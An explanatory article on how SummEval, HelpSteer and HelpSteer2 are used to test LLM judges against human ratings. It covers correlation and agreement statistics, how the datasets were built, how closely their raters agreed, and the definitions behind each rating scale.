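# SummEval, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 as tests of LLM judges

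## How an automatic judge is checked against human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human rater. A prompt names a criterion, such as coherence, explains what it means and sets a scale. The model then returns a score, sometimes with a written justification. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and LLM judges have spread quickly as a substitute. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges being used to score finished models, provide feedback during training and label new data.

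SummEval, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 are public collections of texts that people have scored on several named criteria. SummEval contains news summaries, and the other two contain responses from an AI assistant. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) created SummEval to test automatic measures of summary quality. Wang, Dong and colleagues created HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2 (2024) to train models, and researchers only later used these two datasets to test judges.

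LLM judges need checking because a model will return a plausible score for any text, even if the score has little to do with the criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored texts on a different interpretation of a criterion from the one defined in the prompt, or conflated separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. A good result in one setting also does not guarantee a good result in another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from December 2024, came fifth on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences between two chatbot answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures objective correctness.

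Researchers usually have the judge score texts that people have already scored, without showing it the human scores, and then compare the two sets of scores. This is called meta-evaluation because it evaluates an evaluator. They compare the scores separately for each criterion, since the results can differ a good deal and an average would hide the differences. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from April 2025, reached a correlation of 0.75 with human scores for SummEval's consistency (whether a summary's facts match the article) but only 0.49 for relevance (whether it picks out the important content).

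The judge is not always given the same task as the human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that had judges rate fluency on SummEval. Only one gave the judge the definition the human raters had used, and the scales were 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, compared with the original 1 to 5. The choice of statistic therefore matters, because only some can handle scores on different scales.

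### Correlation: do the scores rise and fall together?

Suppose people score five responses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, on the 0-to-4 scale of the HelpSteer datasets, and a judge scores the same responses 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The judge gets the order almost right but scores the two least helpful responses two points too high.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. With h for the human scores, j for the judge's scores and a bar for an average, the formula is

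r = Σ(h − h̄)(j − j̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(j − j̄)² )

The value of r ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect straight line. Here the numerator is 5 and the two sums in the denominator are 10 and 2.8, so r = 5/√28, or about 0.94. Because the formula uses only distances from each rater's average, a judge could add two points to every score, or compress all its scores into half the range, without changing r.

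Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Tied scores each get the average of the places they occupy, so the judge's five scores become the ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and the correlation is 0.95. Spearman depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are, so it is safer than Pearson when we don't know whether the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 3 to 4.

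Kendall correlation also looks only at order, but it counts pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same text higher and discordant if they put different texts higher. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give the version that adjusts for ties, tau-b:

τ = (C − D) / √( (P − T₁)(P − T₂) )

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, P is the number of all pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that each rater ties. For example, five responses make ten pairs. If the judge orders eight as people do, reverses none and ties two, then τ = 8/√(10 × 8), or 0.89. Without ties, a Kendall value of 0.5 means that the judge orders three-quarters of the pairs as people do. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values for the same data. De Raadt and colleagues cite a rule of thumb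 that Spearman is about one and a half times as large over most of the range, so a Spearman of 0.45 in one paper and a Kendall of 0.30 in another may describe equally good judges.

### Agreement: are the scores the same?

The crudest measure of agreement is the share of texts that get identical scores from both raters. In the example that is one in five. Two raters who scored at random would also match now and then, more often if both favoured the same few scores, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

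κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each score. For the five responses, it is one in five, the same as the observed agreement, so plain kappa is exactly 0 even though the judge's ranking is nearly perfect. The correction can be large on real data too. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) matched human preferences on MT-Bench 85% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage excludes comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

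Plain kappa treats a near miss as a total miss, which is too harsh for a scale with ordered steps. Quadratically weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points weighs four times as much as a gap of one:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between paired scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The gaps in the example are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares average 2. The chance figure is the average squared gap across all 25 pairings of a human score with a judge score, which is 4. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 2/4 = 0.50, while the Pearson correlation for the same scores is 0.94.

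An equivalent formula in de Raadt and colleagues shows where the difference comes from:

κ = 2c / ( v₁ + v₂ + (n/(n − 1)) × (m₁ − m₂)² )

Here c is the covariance of the two sets of scores, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, m₁ and m₂ are their averages, and n is the number of texts. The human scores average 2 and the judge's average 3.2. If the averages were equal, the last term would be zero and kappa would be 0.78. The judge's narrow range accounts for the drop from 0.94 to 0.78, and its leniency accounts for the larger drop from 0.78 to 0.50.

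Critics of weighted kappa object that its weights are a matter of choice. A kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were used. De Raadt and colleagues give an example in which two observers rated one teacher on 35 items. The same ratings give a kappa of 0.61 without weights, 0.68 with weights that grow in proportion to the gap between the two ratings, and 0.77 with weights that grow with its square.

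Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea of dividing observed disagreement by chance disagreement. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It also lets the researcher choose how to measure the distance between two scores. In Krippendorff's illustration, which has four raters, twelve items and seven missing ratings, alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' scores pooled together, whereas kappa uses each rater's distribution of scores separately. With equal steps, the example judge has an alpha of 0.45, slightly below its kappa. *VEX-Bench* (2026)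 reports the convention that an alpha of 0.800 indicates reliable agreement and 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions.

Fabbri and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha for SummEval's human raters, while Wang and colleagues report quadratically weighted kappa for HelpSteer2, so the two datasets' agreement figures are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues chose kappa because they had about 1,000 raters, few of whom had scored the same responses. This reason alone does not rule out alpha, which is designed to handle missing ratings.

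### When the two kinds of measure part ways

On the simulated and real ratings that de Raadt and colleagues examined, weighted kappa and the correlations usually led to the same conclusion, and Pearson and weighted kappa differed little when the raters had similar averages and similar spread. An LLM judge may not meet that condition, because its standard for a 3 may differ from the human raters' standard.

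In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges for both correlation and agreement with human ratings, using 1,994 answers that three experts had each scored for accuracy. Of these judges, 36 reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

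Comparing alpha with Spearman can also help show why judges disagree. If judges rank texts alike but use different parts of the scale, alpha will be low and Spearman high. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, compared three judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3) on 200 samples and found the two figures nearly identical, even on a metric where alpha was only 0.42. Those judges disagreed about which texts were better, so adjusting their scales would not have brought them into agreement.

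The purpose of the scores determines which measure should count for more. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses correlation because its purpose is to rank systems. It adds kappa for the pass-or-fail decision, since a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can rank papers well and still fail some that should pass. The five responses show the same problem with a lenient judge. A developer who keeps every response that scores 3 or more would keep two using the human scores and four using the judge's.

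### System-level and summary-level correlation

A correlation also depends on how the scores are grouped. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe the two standard ways to calculate it when several systems have summarised the same articles. System-level correlation averages each system's judge scores and human ratings over all articles, then correlates the two sets of averages. Summary-level correlation compares the judge scores and human ratings of the different systems' summaries within each article, then averages the resulting correlations over all articles.

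The invented scores below show how far apart the two can lie. Each cell gives the human score, then the judge's.

| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| B | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| C | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Pearson r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The judge's averages equal the human averages for all three systems, so the system-level correlation is 1. The correlation within each article is 0. The judge overrates some summaries and underrates others, but its errors cancel over the four articles. It could therefore be used to find the best system, but not to pick the best summary of a given article. Some studies instead calculate the summary-level correlation over all the summaries in one pool, without grouping them by article. That also gives 0 here, but the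 two versions generally differ, so a paper should state which one it uses.

Real measures show the same pattern, but less strongly. Deutsch and colleagues report that ROUGE-1, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, has a correlation with SummEval's human scores of about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 at the summary level.

System-level figures are also less certain than they look, because they rest on few systems. SummEval's human scores cover only 16. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, Deutsch and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the system-level Kendall correlation that ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the measure might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. Correlations also tend to be higher when systems vary widely in quality, since it is easy to tell a very good system from a very bad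 one. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) kept only pairs of systems with small differences in automatic score, which researchers commonly have to decide between. For those pairs, its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near 0.

### Validity and reliability

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is intended to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues link unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. A judge can have either property without the other. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model from April 2025, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of any judge for which they measured it. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, meaning that the order of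 the two answers swayed its verdict. Its choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 percentage points. The high reliability is not very surprising, since the researchers ran every judge at a setting that suppresses random variation, and a model that always leans the same way will give very consistent verdicts.

Correlation with human scores is evidence of convergent validity, which a new measure has if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Noise and errors in the human scores weaken this evidence. The correlation also does not show whether the judge is measuring the criterion in its prompt or something that correlates with it. In HelpSteer2, human scores for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so a judge that rated helpfulness when asked to rate correctness could still do very well on both.

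## SummEval: four criteria for news summaries

Before SummEval, most researchers compared summarisation systems by their ROUGE scores. Many papers added a human evaluation, but each covered few systems and used its own procedure, so nobody could compare results across papers. Fabbri and colleagues wanted to know how well ROUGE and other metrics correlated with human opinion of recent systems, so they needed a large set of summaries rated under a single procedure.

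Fabbri and colleagues started from CNN/DailyMail, a 2015 collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries. They obtained 44 sets of system outputs for the collection's test articles from the research teams behind 23 papers. They picked 100 of those articles at random and had people rate the summaries that 16 systems had written for them, 1,600 in all.

The systems date from 2017 to 2019. Four are extractive, meaning they copy sentences from the article. The simplest, LEAD-3, takes the first three. The other twelve are abstractive and write their own text, though many also copy long stretches of the article. They include T5, BART and Pegasus, which were trained on large amounts of general text and then on summaries, and OpenAI's GPT-2, which was not trained on summaries. All sixteen systems are much weaker than the models now used as judges.

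The paper's table of human scores has 17 rows for systems because it includes two versions of Pegasus, trained on different text. Another row covers the reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail. The total of 1,600 summaries can include only one version of Pegasus.

Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary, for a total of 12,800 annotations with four scores each. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and earned about $12 an hour. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups received the same instructions.

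Raters read the article and then scored its summaries from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each criterion. They saw the summaries in groups of five, in a different random order for each rater. Every group included the reference summary to give raters a common point of comparison. (The published rating form mentions six summaries, A to F, so the group size may have changed at some stage.) LLM judges usually work under different conditions. For example, the prompts in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) give the judge one summary at a time. The other summaries in a group may have influenced some of the human scores, and a judge that sees one summary alone cannot reproduce that effect.

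The reference summaries were also a mediocre standard for comparison. The experts gave them an average of 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. Of the 17 system rows, 12 scored higher than the references on coherence, 10 on relevance and 14 on consistency. One reference, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. Raters treated such material as invented because it did not come from the article, and the experts gave this reference 2.0 for consistency. Many references also lack coherence because they are bullet points run together into a paragraph.

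### Two sets of definitions

The rating form defines each criterion in a sentence or two. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) reproduces its wording almost exactly. The main text of the SummEval paper has longer definitions, which are similar but not equivalent to those on the form. Two of them quote guidelines from the Document Understanding Conference, an earlier series of summarisation evaluations.

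| Criterion | On the form that raters saw | In the paper's main text |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The sentences fit together and sound natural, taking the summary as a whole | The summary is well organised and builds from sentence to sentence, instead of heaping up related facts |
| Consistency | The summary reproduces the article's facts accurately and makes nothing up | Every statement in the summary follows from the article; raters should penalise invented facts |
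| Fluency | Individual sentences are well written and grammatical | Individual sentences have no formatting problems, capitalisation errors or obvious grammatical faults |
| Relevance | The summary contains all the important points of the article, and only those | The summary includes only important information; raters should penalise redundancy and excess |

A summary that states one important fact and stops should lose marks for relevance under the form's definition, because it leaves out most of the key points, but it has no obvious fault under the paper's definition, since everything in it is important. An early version of the paper also mentioned that raters were instructed to penalise summaries that were too long, but the published version omits this. The form mentions neither length nor redundancy. Fabbri and colleagues may have given such instructions separately, but it is hard to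 be sure what the raters had in mind when they scored a long summary.

The difference is easier to see for fluency. The paper prints its example summaries entirely in lower case, with a space before many of the full stops, and the experts gave one of them a perfect 5.0 for fluency. If they saw the text as printed, they cannot have been penalising capitalisation errors.

These differences matter because researchers often build judge prompts from the paper instead of the form. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (September 2026) still uses the paper's fluency definition, including its rule against capitalisation errors. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) also takes its definitions from the paper, but one of its prompts tells the judge to ignore capitalisation. Gao and colleagues tried the form's wording, as did Kotonya, Krishnasamy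 and colleagues in *Little Giants* (2023). A judge that follows the paper's definition exactly may correlate less well with the experts' scores simply because it applies a rule they did not.

### Two rounds of expert ratings

Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with equal steps between scores, was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. Both figures are well below the conventional minimum of 0.667. The experts then went through a second round and their alpha rose to 0.71. (The paper's first version gives slightly different expert figures, 0.43 and 0.72.)

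In the second round, the experts went back only to cases where their scores differed by more than two points. If two experts were within a point of each other, the third had to recheck their own score. With scores of 5, 5 and 2, for example, the expert who gave the 2 would reread the summary. If no two scores were that close, as with 5, 3 and 1, all three experts rechecked. They could see each other's first-round scores while doing so.

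The rise in alpha could mean that the experts corrected mistakes, or that they gave way to one another. There is good reason to think they corrected mistakes. A gap of three or four points on a five-point scale is too large to be just a difference in strictness. It often has a specific cause that raters can check by rereading the article, such as an invented fact that one rater noticed and another missed. Alpha, calculated this way, also weights gaps by their square, so a fairly small number of corrections could raise it a lot.

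However, the procedure put pressure on the expert in the minority. If one expert spotted an invented fact and gave a 2 for consistency, while the other two missed it and each gave a 5, only the expert who was right had to reconsider, and could see both 5s while doing so. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the first-round average. They encouraged the experts to stay critical and to discuss contested cases.

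The design also caused some of the rise in alpha. Very large gaps between scores are likely to be partly due to chance, so rescoring only the texts with the largest gaps tends to shrink those gaps, even if nobody sees anyone else's scores. The small gaps don't change, so alpha goes up.

The second round probably corrected some scores and led experts to concede on others, in proportions that vary by criterion. For consistency and fluency, an expert can check a disputed score against the article or the rules of grammar, so the revised scores are likely to be more accurate. Coherence and relevance depend more on taste, so a changed score is more likely to be a concession. The experts' scores still differed most on these two criteria after the second round.

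The revised scores are probably the better labels for testing a judge, but 0.71 does not measure how closely experts agree when they work alone. The first-round figure of 0.41 is a better guide, although it reflects some careless errors. *Summarization Repository* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the documentation for the released data, describes the raters as three independent experts, which is accurate only for the first round.

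### The gap between crowd and experts

In the first round, the crowd workers' agreement with one another was modest, but slightly higher than the experts'. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for every summary and found a Pearson correlation close to 0 between the two sets of averages, so the crowd workers' agreement did not show that they were judging the summaries as the experts did.

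The paper illustrates the gap with three summaries of one story about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. Each cell below gives the experts' average, then the crowd's.

| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear and accurate | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| 2. Confused and inaccurate | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
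| 3. Accurate but garbled | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The first summary is a competent account of the accident. All three experts gave it full marks on every criterion, while the crowd workers rated it a little above average.

The second summary opens with David Meadwell, the tourist who filmed the fall, and continues with "he lost his footing", so Meadwell appears to be the one who slipped. Later it says the incident was caught on a manhole cover, when it was caught on camera. The experts marked the summary down heavily for consistency and coherence but not for fluency, since each sentence is grammatical on its own. The crowd workers gave it 3.4 for consistency and rated it above the first summary for relevance.

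The third summary is factually correct but repetitive. One sentence repeats that the guard drops his rifle, and another ends with the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave the summary 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency.

Fabbri and colleagues think the crowd gave this third summary 3.2 for consistency because the workers mistook its repetition for a factual problem. A simpler explanation is that the workers may have scored all four criteria from one general impression, since their averages for this summary all lie between 2.8 and 3.2. The published version of the paper also raises this possibility, because the amount of disagreement among crowd workers followed much the same pattern on all four criteria.

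A near-zero correlation does not show which group was right. The three examples favour the experts, because the summaries do contain the faults they marked down, but the authors chose those examples to make the point. Later researchers have generally sided with the experts. *WIDAR* (Jain, Mavi and colleagues, 2022) used only the expert averages for this reason, and Gao and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with the three experts. So the "human scores" in a SummEval result are usually the average ratings of three people who had all written about summarisation.

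### Where the scores bunch

The experts used the scale very differently from one criterion to the next. The table below covers the 17 system rows, each averaging the experts' scores over the 100 articles.

| Criterion | Lowest average | Highest average | Rows at 4.7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.28 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Relevance | 3.15 | 4.27 | 0 |
| Fluency | 3.65 | 4.94 | 13 |
| Consistency | 3.27 | 4.99 | 12 |

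All twelve high rows are above 4.8 on consistency. The four extractive systems score between 4.97 and 4.99, as expected, because a system that copies whole sentences has little chance to get a fact wrong. Differences at this end of the scale are tiny. Each average rests on 300 expert scores, so the gap between BanditSum (4.99) and NEUSUM (4.98) comes to about three points in total, which three scores of 4 instead of 5 would produce.

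The remaining five systems account for nearly all the variation. Fast-abs-rl, Pointer Generator and Bottom-Up score between 4.25 and 4.67, while GPT-2 and Improve-abs score much lower, at 3.40 and 3.27. Those two account for 78% of the variance among the 17 consistency averages. For coherence, the two systems furthest from the mean account for 45%.

This can make a judge's system-level Pearson correlation for consistency misleadingly high and its Kendall correlation misleadingly low. The Pearson correlation depends mainly on whether the judge gives low scores to GPT-2 and Improve-abs. A judge that does so can reach a high correlation without being able to tell the other systems apart. Kendall correlation depends on how the judge orders each pair of rows. The 17 rows make 136 pairs, and 66 of those are among the top twelve, whose averages all lie within 0.17 points of one another. Nearly half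 of the Kendall correlation therefore depends on differences that the experts barely registered, and a judge could order many of these pairs differently, which would lower its correlation considerably, without making any error that matters.

Bunching also makes it harder to tell where the experts agree. Measured in points, their scores for the same summary differed most on coherence and relevance. But when Gao and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations between each expert's scores and the average of all three over the whole dataset, the correlations were higher for coherence (0.88, 0.91 and 0.82) than for fluency (0.78, 0.88 and 0.70). All of these figures are inflated because each expert's own scores are part of the average. Coherence probably has the higher correlations because its scores are well spread out, so a one-point disagreement seldom reverses the order of two summaries. Most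 fluency scores are close to 5, where a single point can move a summary past a large part of the dataset.

The criteria also overlap. Improve-abs is last on all four, and the same five systems (BART, T5, the two versions of Pegasus and LEAD-3) take the top five places on both coherence and relevance. LEAD-3 is strikingly close to the best system on coherence, only 0.02 points behind, although news articles tend to put their main points first. A judge could therefore do well on one criterion while actually rating another, as in HelpSteer2.

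GPT-2 is the most useful exception. It ranks seventh on coherence, with 3.63, but sixteenth on consistency, which suggests that its summaries are readable but contain a lot of made-up content. A judge that confused the two criteria would probably rank it incorrectly.

### The first use: testing ROUGE and its rivals

Fabbri and colleagues tested 14 automatic metrics, none of which was a prompted language model. Most compare a summary with one or more references. ROUGE-3 counts the three-word sequences that the two texts share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. CHRF compares short strings of characters. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches, and BertScore uses an earlier language model, BERT, to match words with similar meanings. Because the CNN/DailyMail references were so uneven, Fabbri and colleagues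 added ten references by crowd workers for each article.

The table shows some of the system-level Kendall correlations with the experts' scores. The last row, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article, is a simple statistic rather than a quality metric.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
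| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BertScore (F-score) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| CHRF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The paper's coherence, consistency and relevance figures are all multiples of 1/136. Seventeen systems form 136 pairs, while 16 form only 120, so the calculation apparently included both versions of Pegasus. On coherence, ROUGE-1 put 85 of the 136 pairs in the same order as the experts and 51 in the opposite order. CHRF, the best metric on this criterion, got 41 pairs wrong. Metrics that match words or characters can't directly detect whether one sentence leads to the next, so weak results on coherence are to be expected.

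The high figures for consistency overstate how well the metrics detect factual errors. ROUGE-3 got 116 of the 136 pairs right, but the length of copied passages did nearly as well, and that statistic doesn't check any facts. The share of a summary's word pairs that do not occur in the article correlates with consistency at −0.54. Among these systems, the ones that copied more made fewer factual errors, so a metric could score well by rewarding copying. Fabbri and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Summary length also correlates with consistency, at 0.43, which raises the same doubt.

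Small changes to a metric could also change its result a lot. The BertScore variant that measures how much of the reference a summary covers scored 0.66 on consistency, while the variant that measures how much of the summary matches the reference scored −0.19. Deutsch and colleagues later found a very wide confidence interval for ROUGE-2, so most of the rankings among these metrics are uncertain.

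Which criterion looked easiest also depended on whether the comparison used individual summaries or whole systems. The first version of the paper reported Pearson correlations, apparently over individual summaries. ROUGE-1 did best on relevance, at 0.36, followed by coherence at 0.20, consistency at 0.18 and fluency at 0.15. In the published version, which compares whole systems, consistency and fluency had the highest correlations. This would make sense if most individual summaries scored close to 5 on consistency and fluency. The scores would then vary too little between summaries for a metric to track, but averaging over 100 articles would reveal the few weak systems. The correlations in the first version were low, but still higher than the near-zero correlation between the crowd workers and the experts.

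These results are now dated, but they made SummEval a standard test for new metrics. Jain and colleagues used it in 2022 to develop WIDAR, a version of ROUGE that also compares the summary with the article itself. They reported gains over ROUGE of 26% on coherence, 76% on consistency, 82% on fluency and 15% on relevance, all from a low starting point. In 2023 the organisers of Eval4NLP, a research competition, used the same 1,600 summaries as practice material for prompted language models. According to Kotonya and colleagues, who took part, the organisers averaged the four criteria into a single score for each summary. A model could do well on that score without telling the criteria apart.

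## HelpSteer and HelpSteer2: five attributes of assistant responses

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA created HelpSteer to train the company's language models and released it in November 2023. At the time, developers commonly trained assistants on human preferences. People compared two responses to the same prompt and chose the better one. Developers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, and then trained the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

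A choice between two responses does not show why one is better. People often prefer longer responses, perhaps because they contain more relevant information. A reward model can learn to favour length itself, and the assistant may then write long responses that are no more useful. Wang and colleagues wanted to make the reasons explicit, so they had people score each response for overall helpfulness and for four qualities that might contribute to it: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They call all five "attributes", which play the same role as SummEval's criteria.

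The scores are used in a training method called SteerLM. Developers first train a model to predict the five human scores for any response. They use it to score another collection of conversations, then train the assistant on those conversations with the scores attached, so that it learns what a response with low verbosity or high correctness looks like. Wang and colleagues left out an optional fourth step, which retrains the assistant on its own output, because it brought little benefit. The finished assistant can write responses to match requested scores. As Wang and colleagues raised its verbosity setting, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters.

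### One rating per response

HelpSteer contains 10,459 prompts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, wrote about half of them, and the rest came from templates. Many ask the assistant to work from a supplied text, for example to summarise it, rewrite it or extract information from it. SteerLM had done poorly on such tasks after training on Open Assistant, an earlier dataset built by volunteers, who may have found long prompts unappealing. The average HelpSteer prompt is 2,492 characters long, five times as long as the average response.

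An NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. That would make 41,836 responses, of which 37,120 remained after quality checks. A judge tested on HelpSteer therefore has to distinguish better from worse responses by a single 2023 model.

About 200 people in the United States rated the responses. They had to pass an English assessment, take a training course and rate 35 sample responses as a test. Scale AI then had at least two people review each rating. The raters scored every response on its own. Wang and colleagues chose this method partly because it scales better than comparing responses in pairs. Four responses need four ratings, but six pairwise comparisons.

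Only one person rated each response in HelpSteer, as Wang and colleagues confirm in their slides on HelpSteer2, so nobody can calculate how well the raters agreed. If a judge gives a response 4 for coherence and the dataset has a 2, there is no second rating to show which of them is unusual. The one agreement figure in the HelpSteer paper, a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.383, comes from a separate exercise in which 12 volunteers ranked responses from three finished assistants. It does not measure agreement on the dataset's scores.

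### The scales from 0 to 4

Both datasets use the same five scales, with almost identical wording. The table gives them in shortened form.

| Score | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request | Completely accurate, with nothing necessary missing | Perfectly clear and free of contradictions | Expert: specialist vocabulary | Particularly long, wordy or detailed for the request |
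| 3 | Mostly helpful, with some room for improvement | Mostly accurate; a little is missing, but nothing is misleading or invented | Mostly clear, with one or two confusing places | Advanced: the level of a university student of the subject | On the long side, but not yet exhaustive or rambling |
| 2 | Partly helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way | A mix of right and wrong, perhaps with minor inventions | A little unclear, with some inconsistencies | Intermediate: most people with a high-school education can follow | Neither especially long nor especially short for the request |
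| 1 | Barely helpful, but usable in a small way | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly hard to follow | Simple: requires some schooling | On the short side, but could still lose some words |
| 0 | Useless; misses the point of the request | Completely wrong or irrelevant | Incomprehensible | Basic: children can understand it | As short as it can be |

A higher score is always better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but for complexity and verbosity it only means that the response is more complex or more verbose. The guidelines state that a verbosity score of 4 can describe either a rich, insightful answer or a repetitive one. A judge that scored verbosity by how appropriate the length is would give a perfectly concise answer the highest score when the raters gave it the lowest.

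The original HelpSteer assistant ran with all five attributes set to 4. After training on HelpSteer2, whose responses are about three times as long, Wang and colleagues got better results with complexity and verbosity set to 2 and the other three still at 4. They also built two reward models that predict all five scores and combine them into one. They searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, and the weight for verbosity came out negative. In the smaller model, which has 70 billion parameters, each extra point of verbosity lowered the combined score by 0.4, and each extra point of correctness raised it by 0.8.

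#### Verbosity depends on the question

Raters judged verbosity against what the prompt called for, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. The HelpSteer2 guidelines illustrate this with a prompt that asks whether a paragraph about the song "Lay It All on Me" by Rudimental contains any religious comments, yes or no. The first response is "No" and the second is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

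| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The full sentence | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The sentence has only eight words but gets a 2 because the question needs just one word. It also loses a point for helpfulness, presumably because the user asked for a yes or a no.

In another example in the guidelines, the prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response is a single 28-word sentence that blames the disease on a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It scores 1 for verbosity, lower than the eight-word sentence about the song, because someone who asks for a list expects more than one sentence. A judge that only counted words would rank these two responses in the wrong order.

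#### What correctness, coherence and complexity include

Correctness covers factual accuracy, completeness and whether the response carries out the task. The HelpSteer guidelines include a prompt that asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One response repeats the first sentence of the passage. Everything in it is true, but it gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. A judge asked only whether the response contained false statements would probably rate it much higher.

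On the correctness scale, a response can get a 3 with some information missing, but not if it contains any misleading or invented claim. An otherwise excellent answer with one small fabrication should therefore get no more than a 2. A researcher who gives the judge a one-line definition of correctness instead of the full scale can easily leave this rule out.

The copied sentence about blue light gets full marks for coherence, since a response can be clear without being useful. Coherence covers consistency of content and style as well as clarity. Under the general definition, a coherent response should also not repeat itself, but repetition does not appear in the descriptions of the individual scores, and the HelpSteer2 form has a separate box for it. A repetitive response may lose points for coherence but gain them for verbosity, and raters had to decide how heavily to penalise the repetition.

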